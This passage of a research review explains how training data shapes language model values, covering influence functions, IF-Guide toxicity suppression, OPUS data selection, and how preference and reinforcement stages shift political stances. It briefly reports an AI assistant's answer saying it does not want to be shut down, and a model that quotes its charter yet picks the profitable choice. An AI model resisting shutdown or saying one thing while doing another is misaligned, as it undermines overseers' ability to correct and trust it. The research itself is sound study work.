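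In the main experiment, the researchers mid-trained one version of the largest model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, using 190 million tokens for each. They then fine-tuned both versions on 8,192 examples in which the two motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflict.

| Mid-training documents | Choices that fit the documents, neutral fine-tuning | With 2% contrary examples |
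|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

When fine-tuning favoured neither motive, the mid-training text determined which one the model followed. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the other motive, most of the model's choices no longer matched the mid-training text. Smaller models were similarly sensitive. This is consistent with Tice and colleagues' result with Python tasks, which gave their models no reason to choose misaligned actions. Values from mid-training may survive unrelated later training but not training that contradicts them.

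Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules it had seen only in the charter documents. They fine-tuned the models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules and tested them on the other two. The charter documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when they replaced the documents showing AIs following the two rules with general descriptions of that behaviour.

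The type of post-training also mattered. In another model, charter documents raised charter-following choices by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the profitable ship.

The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues, who used much less general post-training than commercial developers do, say their methods may not match those of the leading companies. Still, the results show a weakness in counting tokens. The 164 contrary examples contain less than a thousandth as much text as the mid-training documents, so they would barely change a total weighted by tokens. Questioning the model might not reveal the change either. In conversation, the two charter-trained versions of the largest model were about equally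 accurate about the rules and endorsed them about equally often, but one followed the charter in 90% of the test cases and the other in 13%.

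## Weighting documents by their influence on the model

A document's length is a poor guide to how much it changes a model, as Tice and colleagues showed with a small set of synthetic documents. Toxicity and value classifiers use only a document's text, but Xu and colleagues argue that its usefulness for training also depends on the goal, the model and how far training has progressed.

An influence function estimates how a chosen behaviour of one particular model would change if training gave a document slightly more weight. Multiplying each document's value score by its influence, so that documents with little effect hardly count, gives a misleading corpus figure. The reason is easier to see once it is clear how influence works.

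### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N documents. A researcher adds a small extra weight ε to document z, so that training now minimises

average loss + ε L(z; θ),

where L(z; θ) is the loss on z. At a minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) is zero. Extra weight on z moves the minimum, and the gradient stays at zero only if

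H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z; θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ).

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The behaviour of interest is the query f(θ), for example the log-probability of a particular answer to a prompt. It changes by its own slope times the movement of the parameters:

I(z, f) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ).

−∇L(z; θ) gives the direction in which the parameters would move to fit z better. H⁻¹ makes the movement small where it would greatly worsen the fit to the rest of the corpus, and large where the other documents hardly constrain the parameters. ∇f(θ) measures how strongly the query changes with each parameter.

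For example, a model might have two parameters, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5. If the slopes of the document's loss are −0.4 and −0.1, giving the document extra weight moves the parameters by 0.4 / 4 = 0.1 and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 per unit of ε. If the query slopes are both 1, the influence is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The second parameter contributes most of this, although the document's loss depends more on the first.

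A positive influence means more weight on z raises f. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −I(z, f)/N.

### Approximations and their cost

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so it has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) that older methods avoid storing the matrix but can need thousands of steps to apply its inverse, each taking about as much computation as a gradient. The formula also needs a gradient for every training document.

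They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, which leaves one block of the Hessian per layer. Within a layer, it treats the incoming activations as independent of the gradients that flow back from the output, so two small matrices can replace the block. For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, the full block has 16 trillion entries, while the two matrices have 8 million in total. A final correction re-estimates the curvature along the main directions of these matrices.

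Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model they know of in earlier influence work had 300 million. The estimates were about as accurate as those of an older iterative method and much faster to compute. To compute fewer gradients, the researchers processed dozens of queries together and searched only part of the pre-training corpus, so they probably missed some of the most influential text. They also left the attention layers out of the influence calculation.

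*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence functions to several training stages. It tested the effect of leaving out attention in a network with about 1.6 million parameters. This lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52 and the running time after set-up from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds.

Gradient projection saves memory by compressing each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers. One version, CountSketch, assigns each entry of the gradient to a random bin, gives it a random sign, and adds up each bin. Unrelated entries cancel on average, so the expected inner product of two compressed gradients equals the inner product of the full gradients. With 8,192 bins, a gradient of 10 million entries shrinks by a factor of about 1,220. Projection doesn't account for curvature, so researchers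 either add an approximation of it or omit it. TracIn, a widely used method, omits it and compares plain gradients at several saved checkpoints.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) report in *IF-GUIDE* that scoring a billion tokens with EK-FAC and a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 145 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor. Batching and lower numerical precision made this about 2.5 times faster. With a 160-million-parameter model as a stand-in, scoring took 7.5 hours. At that rate, OLMo 2's pre-training corpus of 3.9 trillion tokens would need about 29,000 processor hours, which would be feasible for a large developer if such a small model gave useful scores. Coalson and colleagues consider their method impractical so far for commercial models and corpora.

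### Finding the tokens behind toxic output

Coalson and colleagues first tested whether ordinary influence scores can find the text that makes a model toxic. For their query, they used the Detoxify classifier to select toxic continuations from RealToxicityPrompts and averaged the gradients. They trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, scored every training example, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model from scratch.

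The scores were of little use. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the data lowered toxicity by a third, but it also raised perplexity by 21% and reduced accuracy on a word-prediction test by 13%.

Coalson and colleagues give two reasons. High-scoring documents often contained many ordinary tokens, such as punctuation and "the", which make any continuation more likely, toxic or not. And when a whole document gets one score, a short insult in a long, harmless text can go undetected or count against the entire text.

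To deal with the ordinary tokens, they subtracted the average gradient of harmless continuations from that of toxic ones. To deal with long documents, they scored each token separately, which is possible because a document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. The score of token j in document i is

S(i, j) = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i, j),

where g_toxic and g_safe are the two average query gradients and L(i, j) is the loss on that token. (The paper's version lacks the minus sign, apparently by mistake.) A token that makes toxic and harmless continuations equally likely now scores about zero.

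Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens still didn't work, so IF-Guide selects them in three steps:

1. Mark the tokens whose scores are in the top 1%.
2. Rank documents by how many marked tokens they contain and by the sum of those tokens' scores. A document must do well on both to rank high.
3. Work down the ranking and select each marked token and its neighbour on either side, up to 2% of all tokens.

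Training then uses a modified loss:

loss = −Σ log P(token) over the other tokens + λ Σ log P(token) over the selected tokens.

The first sum is the usual loss. The second reverses the sign, so the loss falls when the model gives a selected token a lower probability. If that probability drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the token's term goes from −2.3 to −4.6 (with λ = 1). The selected tokens remain in the model's context for what follows, so IF-Guide trains the model not to produce toxic text while still exposing it to that text.

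For the evaluation, the researchers sampled 25 short continuations for each prompt and scored them with Detoxify. The table gives the results for a Pythia model with a billion parameters. "Worst score" is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, and "toxic prompts" is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more.

| Method | Worst score | Toxic prompts | Perplexity | Word prediction |
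|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Word-list filter | 0.458 | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Detoxify filter | 0.375 | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.437 | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| Reward model during generation | 0.162 | 13.8% | no result | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |
| IF-Guide + reward model | 0.038 | 2.0% | no result | 47.4% |

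The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to tenfold, comes from the smallest model, where the share of toxic prompts fell from 56% to 5.4%. Across the four models trained from scratch, this share fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4, and the average worst score fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5.

The improvement came with a loss of fluency. Perplexity rose by 4% in the smallest model and by 29% in the Llama model. Coalson and colleagues attribute the larger losses to the small training set. When they applied IF-Guide to models that had already finished pre-training, using up to 800 million tokens of further training, toxic prompts became 3.9 to 8.3 times rarer and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. One of these models, with 2.8 billion parameters, had originally trained on a different corpus, The Pile.

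Detoxify both selected the queries and scored the results, which probably makes IF-Guide look more effective than it is. With a different classifier, designed for implicit toxicity such as stereotyping, the share of toxic prompts for the billion-parameter model fell from 56% to 23%, a 2.4-fold reduction compared with 9-fold under Detoxify. The two classifiers measure somewhat different things, so using Detoxify for both steps doesn't explain the whole gap.

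It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from influence and how much from the penalty. In a 410-million-parameter model, the Detoxify filter gave 33% toxic prompts, ignoring the selected tokens during training (λ = 0) gave 26%, and penalising them gave 9%. Selecting tokens by influence therefore worked somewhat better than the filter, but most of the improvement came from the penalty. The published comparisons don't include a penalty on tokens selected by an ordinary classifier, which might have worked almost as well.

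The method is sensitive to its settings. In the same model, selecting one neighbour on each side of a marked token gave 9% toxic prompts, compared with 43% for selecting none and 45% for selecting two. With λ above 1, training broke down and the models repeated tokens endlessly. A likely cause is that the penalty term has no lower limit, since the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero.

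Coalson and colleagues argue that IF-Guide stops a model from learning toxic representations at all. They tested prompts for which the ordinary model would produce a toxic word, and the probability of toxic words decoded from each layer of the IF-Guide model never exceeded 0.4%. But when they shifted the final layer's activations against the direction they had identified for toxicity, the model continued every prompt with toxic text, so it evidently still had the vocabulary and had learned to suppress it.

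### Choosing text during training

Influence can also identify text worth training on. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) chooses documents at every training step according to what the current model would learn from them.

At each step, the method reads a group of candidates and predicts how much each one would lower the loss on a target set. Training on candidate z moves the parameters by −η u(z), where η is the size of the step and u(z) is the candidate's gradient after the training algorithm has rescaled it. If g is the gradient of the loss on the target set, the score is

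U(z) = η u(z) · g − η² u(z) · G,

where G is the sum of u over the candidates already selected in this step. The first term is large if z moves the model towards better performance on the target. The second reduces the score if z would move the model in much the same direction as the selected candidates. It should include the Hessian, but the researchers replaced it with the identity matrix to save computation.

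Suppose η = 0.5 and g = (1, 0.8). Documents A and B both have u = (1, 0), and document C has u = (0, 1). At first, A and B score 0.5 and C scores 0.4. After the method selects A, B's score falls to 0.25 and C's stays at 0.4, so C is now the better choice.

OPUS predicts the effect of the next training step, whereas the influence formula predicts the effect of complete training. It also uses the training algorithm's rescaling instead of H⁻¹. Because the target gradient comes from a small, noisy sample, OPUS draws documents at random, favoring those with higher scores. With CountSketch and a limit of 512 tokens scored per candidate, selection adds only 4.7% to the computation. The token limit would be a drawback for toxicity, since a harmful passage may lie outside the scored tokens.

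The target set was 30 million tokens of pre-training text that resembled questions from standard benchmarks. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 30 billion tokens from FineWeb and averaged the models' results over ten benchmarks.

| Model | Random selection | OPUS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, AdamW training algorithm | 39.3 | 41.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, Muon training algorithm | 40.3 | 41.8 | 1.5 |

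The XL result is weaker than it looks. About four fifths of the gain comes from a single test of pronoun resolution, where the score rose from 36.5% to 48.1%. Both scores are below the 50% expected by chance, since each question has two options. The average gain over the other nine benchmarks is 0.3 points. For GPT-2 Large, the gain is spread much more evenly across the benchmarks.

In a further test, continued pre-training of Qwen3 8B on scientific text gave better results with 0.5 billion tokens selected by OPUS than with all 3 billion tokens.

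A developer could replace the benchmark-like target with a set of honest or considerate answers, but Wang and colleagues tested only knowledge, language and reasoning. Their experiments don't show whether the method can select for values.

### Influence without a query

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, wanted a measure that doesn't depend on a chosen behaviour. They measure how far each example moves the model towards the parameters it will have at the end of training. If θ* is the final point and Δ is one update, the contribution of the update is the fall in squared distance:

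‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − (θ + Δ)‖² = 2Δ · (θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖².

If the final point is 5 units away and the update moves the model 1 unit straight towards it, the squared distance falls from 25 to 16, so the contribution is 9. An update that moves the model farther from that point has a negative contribution. Nishida and colleagues divide each update among its examples and estimate the result from saved checkpoints.

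They applied the measure to 18 training runs of Pythia models, each with 154 checkpoints. Early in training, literary text was relatively common among the examples that contributed most, and text on science and computing was common among those that contributed least. Later, the pattern reversed. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, fewer than 1% of examples moved the parameters away from their final values during most of the first half of training, but 8 to 10% did near the end.

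This kind of influence can't replace a query about values, because it is measured against whatever model training produced. If that model is toxic, the insults that made it toxic count as progress toward it. Nishida and colleagues note that distance between parameters doesn't directly measure changes in behaviour. But their results show that the same text may contribute a lot early in training and little later, so a document's influence isn't fixed.

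### Multiplying value scores by influence

None of these works tests the proposal to multiply value scores by influence. The following example is invented, and none of the cited researchers makes the argument drawn from it.

Suppose a large corpus contains the four documents below. The value score is +1 for a text that endorses honesty, −1 for one that endorses deception, and 0 for neither. The query is the log-probability of honest answers to a set of questions minus that of deceptive answers, so a document with positive influence makes the model more honest.

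| Document | Score | Influence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay in praise of admitting mistakes | +1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Guide to misleading customers | −1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Court report that quotes a fraudster's lies and condemns them | −1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Software manual | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |

There are several ways to combine these numbers, and they disagree even about the sign.

| Summary | Result |
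|---|---|
| Mean score | −0.25 |
| Summed influence | +0.5 |
| Summed product | 0 |
| Mean score weighted by absolute influence | −0.29 |

The summed influence predicts that the model would become more honest if training gave all four documents the same small amount of extra weight. The summed product wrongly suggests no effect.

The guide to misleading customers makes the model less honest, but multiplying two negative numbers turns this harm into a credit of +0.1. The court report is the most helpful document in the group, but it gets the largest penalty because its quotations led the classifier to mark it as deceptive. The software manual also helps a little, perhaps because it is accurate, but its score of zero removes it from the total.

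A better classifier wouldn't solve the problem. Even if it gave the court report the correct score of +1, the summed product would be +0.6, whereas the summed influence is +0.5. The summed product would still count the guide's harm as a benefit and omit the manual's benefit.

Weighting the scores by absolute influence avoids the false credit but discards the direction of the effect. The result of −0.29 means only that, by the classifier's labels, the documents with the most effect on the query lean towards deception. It doesn't predict whether those documents make the model more or less honest.

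If a developer gives more weight to documents with positive scores and less to those with negative scores, in proportion to the score, the predicted change in the query is proportional to the sum of score times influence. A document with a negative score and a negative influence adds to this sum, because reducing the weight of a harmful document is a benefit. A sum of zero means that selecting by this classifier's scores would have no net effect on the model's honesty. The sum is useful for evaluating the classifier, but it doesn't measure the value content of the documents.

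A document's influence on a value-related query already predicts its effect on that value, so multiplying the influence by a content score adds nothing to the prediction. The score is useful for grouping documents and testing whether content predicts effect. In the example, the positive document has an influence of +0.2, and the negative ones average +0.1. If the difference were this small across thousands of documents, the label would be a poor basis for selection. Reading exceptions such as the court report might show why.

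Summed influence can compare one part of a corpus with the rest, but it cannot measure the corpus as a whole. Giving every document the same extra weight leaves their proportions unchanged, so the minimum does not move. In the formula, the gradients of all the documents add up to zero at the minimum, and so do their influences. Because this total is zero, it cannot replace the corpus's value balance.

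Someone also still has to decide what counts as an honest answer. Influence moves that judgement from labelling documents to writing queries.

### Changes with the query, checkpoint and model size

Nishida and colleagues tested how much the choice of query matters by computing TracIn scores for four kinds of held-out text. When the query was scientific text, scientific training examples were strongly overrepresented among the highest scores early in training. When the query was text on literature or hobbies, training examples on science and computing were overrepresented among the lowest scores. These scores did not consistently reproduce the shift from literature to science that they had found without a query. A claim that a document is "influential" therefore needs to specify the query.

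The ranking of examples also depends on the checkpoint used. Replacing the final parameters with those from step 140,000 of 143,000 hardly changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.997), but much earlier checkpoints gave markedly different rankings.

Model size can change which documents count as influential. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training text that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant says it doesn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages only shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing" in an article about Israeli coalition politics. For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a scene in which the crew of a spaceship leaves behind a computer, Hal, that seems lonely. Another influential passage was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

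This seems to conflict with Coalson and colleagues' finding that a 160-million-parameter stand-in works about as well as larger models. Toxicity may be an easier case, because much of it lies in the choice of words. For a value that people express in many different words, influence scores from a small model could mostly reflect shared phrases.

When Grosse and colleagues reversed the order of the key phrases in a training passage, its influence fell to nearly zero, even on the large models. A passage that states the same fact in the opposite order could therefore look irrelevant.

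### Deep networks and groups of documents

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the new minimum is close by. Training of large networks usually stops before reaching a minimum, and retraining them can lead to quite different parameters. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a 2021 study by Basu and colleagues, which found that influence estimates for neural networks match actual retraining poorly. Under a later interpretation, the formula approximates a more local change, in which the model adjusts to the document while staying close to its current state. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against that local change rather than against retraining. They expect influence functions to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits in the network.

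Influence estimates can also be inaccurate when developers select many documents at once. A group's influence is defined as the sum of its members' influences, but the true effect of removing the group can be different. For example, a model that consists of a single number, the average of 100 data points, learns 5 if 50 of the points are 0 and 50 are 10. The influence formula predicts that removing one of the tens lowers the average by 0.05, so removing all 50 should lower it by 2.5. It actually falls by 5, because each removal makes the remaining tens more important. The error is smaller if only 10 of the points are tens and the other 90 are zeros, where the formula predicts a fall of 0.9 and the true fall is 1.

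Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) measured such errors on real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets, including spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups of similar or random examples and retrained without each group. Each group contained between 0.25% and 25% of the data.

The predictions were often far from the true effects, and mostly too small. But they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, so summed influence may be good enough for deciding which group to remove first.

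That conclusion is secure only for the type of model Koh and colleagues tested, logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. They also constructed cases where the predicted and true effects don't follow this pattern, so the good ranking isn't guaranteed even for logistic regression.

In another dataset, made up of sentence pairs written by paid workers, a worker's influence on the model was unrelated to the number of examples that worker had contributed. This is more evidence that the amount of text can be a poor measure of its effect.

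### Checking an estimate by retraining

A researcher can check an influence estimate directly by training the model again without the selected documents. One document among millions has an effect too small to detect, so the test needs groups. For the court report above, that might mean several thousand reports that quote lies and condemn them. The steps would be:

1. Choose several groups of documents with high, low and near-zero predicted influence, and record the predictions.
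2. For each group, train a model without it and replace the missing tokens with ordinary text, so that every model trains on the same amount.
3. Train control models without random groups of the same size, and repeat all the runs with different random seeds.
4. Measure the query on new questions and compare the changes with the predictions.

The control runs separate the effect of removing the chosen documents from the effect of removing any text. The repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance. If the predicted effects are in the right order but the wrong size, as in Koh and colleagues' experiments, a developer can still use them to rank groups of documents.

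Some published checks test how well an influence estimate approximates the exact value, but not whether removing an example would change the model's behaviour as predicted. Nishida and colleagues retrained parts of a 70-million-parameter model and compared their checkpoint-based estimates with the exact contributions. The correlation was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late, which supports the approximation, especially for late training.

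A failed check can also have more than one explanation. When Coalson and colleagues removed the documents with the highest ordinary influence scores, toxicity hardly fell. The scores might have been wrong, or the remaining toxic text might have been enough to keep the model nearly as toxic. In a later run with λ = 0, they ignored the loss on 2% of the tokens, chosen with the improved scores, and the average worst toxicity score fell by nearly half. This suggests that the original scores were at least part of the problem, although the later run used a larger model than the first test.

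## Adding up measures from different training stages

An assistant such as OLMo 2 learns from several datasets in turn, and a developer may want a single measure of the value balance across all of them. The simplest method is to weight each dataset's balance by its size. Post-training data then barely affects the result, because there is so little of it compared with pre-training data. Better weights would depend on the training method, the order of the stages and the behaviour in question.

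### A total weighted by size

Ceron and colleagues published the sizes and left-right counts of four OLMo 2 datasets. They did not combine the figures, so the totals below are new calculations from their data.

| Dataset | Stage | Size | Share of all bytes | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Pre-training | 22.4 TB | 81% | +0.47 |
| Dolmino | Mid-training | 5.14 TB | 19% | +0.51 |
| Fine-tuning data | Post-training | 1.41 GB | 0.005% | +0.84 |
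| Preference data | Post-training | 1.46 GB | 0.005% | +0.73 |

The byte-weighted average is +0.48. If every left-leaning document in the two post-training datasets leaned right instead, and vice versa, the average would fall by less than 0.0002.

Weighting by bytes on disk gives mid-training too much weight, because the developers used only part of Dolmino. If the weights are instead the number of tokens that the 13-billion-parameter version trained on at each stage, the total is +0.47, and post-training still has almost no effect on it.

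With equal weights for the four datasets, the total is +0.64, and reversing the two post-training datasets changes it to −0.15. The conclusion about post-training therefore comes entirely from the weights, and neither set of weights is based on evidence about how the stages affect the model.

### What each stage does with its text

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text, as pre-training and mid-training do, but the loss that *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives for this stage covers only the answer. A conversation can be labelled left or right because of the user's partisan question, even though the model never learns to produce that question.

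OLMo 2's preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has a different loss:

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β [log(P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))].

P is the probability the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a setting, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so a stance that both answers share has little effect.

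| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Balance of the text | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | Left-leaning | +1 | Roughly none |
| Left-leaning | Right-leaning | 0 | Left |
| Right-leaning | Left-leaning | 0 | Right |

Counting the text scores a pair of left-leaning answers as maximally partisan, although training on that pair pushes the model in neither direction. A pair with one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer counts as balanced, but it pushes the model toward whichever side was chosen. Ceron and colleagues' +0.73 for the preference data has this problem because a single label per pair can't show how the chosen answer differed from the rejected one.

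The update from a pair also shrinks as the model learns that pair. Its size is proportional to σ(−m), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.05 when m reaches 3.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers, and a program or a reward model (a network trained to score answers) rates them. The dataset supplies only the prompts, so most of the text the model learns from doesn't exist before training begins. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, whatever values they express.

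The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, also differs between stages. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used 0.0002 for mid-training, 0.00005 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.000005 for reinforcement learning. Multiplying each stage's tokens by its learning rate would not make the stages comparable, because in those experiments reinforcement learning changed the model more than fine-tuning did, despite a lower learning rate and fewer examples.

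### The same preference data, different results

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances of four models (3 to 8 billion parameters) through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

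Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early in training, often by a large amount. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and the researchers' classifier labelled 72% of the relevant examples neutral. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset in which 67% of the relevant examples are supportive, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The compilers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to influence their opinions about immigration.

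The researchers then compared three methods of preference training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is reinforcement learning with a reward model and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO is described above. SimPO drops DPO's comparison with the starting model and requires a fixed margin between the two answers. They first used standard preference data. They then wrote 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it, and marked the supporting answer as chosen. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive answer.

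| Method | Standard data, immigration | Standard data, climate change | New pairs, immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.15 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference data produces minimal change because its chosen and rejected answers take similar stances. That explanation fits the DPO results well but the other results poorly. A change of 0.27 is larger than some of the changes they attribute to supervised fine-tuning, and PPO and SimPO moved stances on immigration no further with the contrasting pairs than with the standard data. The two sets of runs may have started from different fine-tuned models, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

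The last column is the strongest evidence against using a single total. The same 9,453 pairs changed support by 0, 0.15 or 0.53, depending on the training method. A weight for "preference data" would have to be specific to one method, and probably to one group of settings, because PPO changed the model more when the researchers reduced the penalty.

### How much of an earlier stage survives

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the data more systematically. They built 11 training sets from survey questions that the majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. One group's answers made up 0% of the examples in the first set, 10% in the second, and so on up to 100%. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in five ways: supervised fine-tuning alone, or followed by DPO, GRPO,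 or both in either order.

For each finished model, they counted the answers that matched each group's majority. The agreement score is

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2).

A model that reproduced the mixture in its training data would score 0.7 when 70% of the answers were Democratic. On rephrased training questions, the scores were more extreme than the mixture along all five training paths. The exaggeration was strongest for supervised fine-tuning alone and for paths ending in DPO, and weakest when GRPO came after DPO, so the order of these two stages affected the result even with the same data. On questions that the training hadn't covered, the scores moved in the same direction but by less, and barely changed once one group supplied more than 70% of the answers.

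A weighted sum assumes that ten more percentage points of Democratic text always have the same effect. These curves are steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the effect depends on the starting mixture. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the scores stayed close to the mixture, so the apparent weight of the data also depends on how a developer questions the model.

Liu and colleagues also tested how far a later training stage can undo the effects of an earlier one. They fine-tuned 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each version further on each of the 11 mixtures. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version to about 0.5. DPO on a balanced mixture left the versions close to where they started, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing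 answers to reach 0.5. On some training paths that used GRPO, no mixture brought certain versions to 0.5.

The first stage contributes almost nothing to the total if supervised fine-tuning follows it, more if DPO or GRPO follows it, and the most if both do.

Two models with the same score can differ because of their earlier training. The researchers told models to disregard earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Among models that went through two training stages and ended up preferring Democratic answers, this changed 39% of the relevant answers in those that were neutral after the first stage, 14% in those that already favoured Democrats, and 2% in those that had favoured Republicans. A measure of the current leaning of the data or the model would not show this difference.

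### Value changes from text without the value

A content score gives zero weight to text that takes no stance on the value in question, but two experiments suggest such text can still change that value.

Seawell and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 8B mid-trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They then trained it further on general instructions and answers ("helpfulness data") or on programming tasks. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 examples and reinforcement learning 1,500. The table gives scores on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. The score before any further training was 60.2%.

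| Further training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Programming data | 65.2% | 30.3% |

Neither the helpfulness data nor the programming data is mainly about animals, so a count of compassionate text would presumably put both near zero. But supervised fine-tuning on the helpfulness data lowered the model's score by 24.5 points, while fine-tuning on the programming data did not lower it. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data uses the same internal representations as moral judgement, while programming uses others, but they did not examine the representations.

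The conclusion that programming data preserves compassion holds only for supervised fine-tuning, since reinforcement learning on programming halved the score. Reinforcement learning may have damaged the model more generally, because both models trained with it also scored about half as much as the fine-tuned ones on a separate test of moral reasoning in three languages. The helpfulness model also scored only 22% on the control questions, compared with 56% before fine-tuning. All five versions had the compassion training, so the experiment can't distinguish a loss of the compassion it added from a loss of whatever Llama had before. The measurements are also noisy. On English questions about moral reasoning, the programming model's lead over the helpfulness model was 25.5 points in one run and 2.8 in another.

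In the other experiment, Liu and colleagues used models with known political, educational or religious leanings as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a test of pronoun resolution, a test of general knowledge or a set of school arithmetic problems. Smaller models trained on those answers acquired the teacher's leaning with all three kinds of question. A classifier that checks the training text for opinions would not find the source of this change.

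This matters for real datasets because developers often use one model to write or rate another's training data, as they did for OLMo 2's preference pairs.

### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models can bring in the values of a different corpus. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, which psychologists call agency. Those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love, family and friendship, which psychologists call communion. The pre-trained versions of Llama and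 Gemma differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With about 100,000 preference pairs or more, the difference between the two largely disappeared, but reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both. The researchers tested only single words on two dimensions of value, so 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. They also started from instruction-tuned versions, so some of the gap could come from Meta's and Google's post-training as well as from their corpora.

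A developer who uses such a reward model passes on preferences that come partly from someone else's pre-training. A total calculated from the developer's own datasets leaves out those preferences.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for values inside base models. They wrote roughly 200 scenarios for each of the five moral foundations and found the direction in each model's activations that best separated each foundation from the others. They then tested these directions on human-labelled Reddit posts. In seven base models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed some separation, though in some cases only slightly more than chance.

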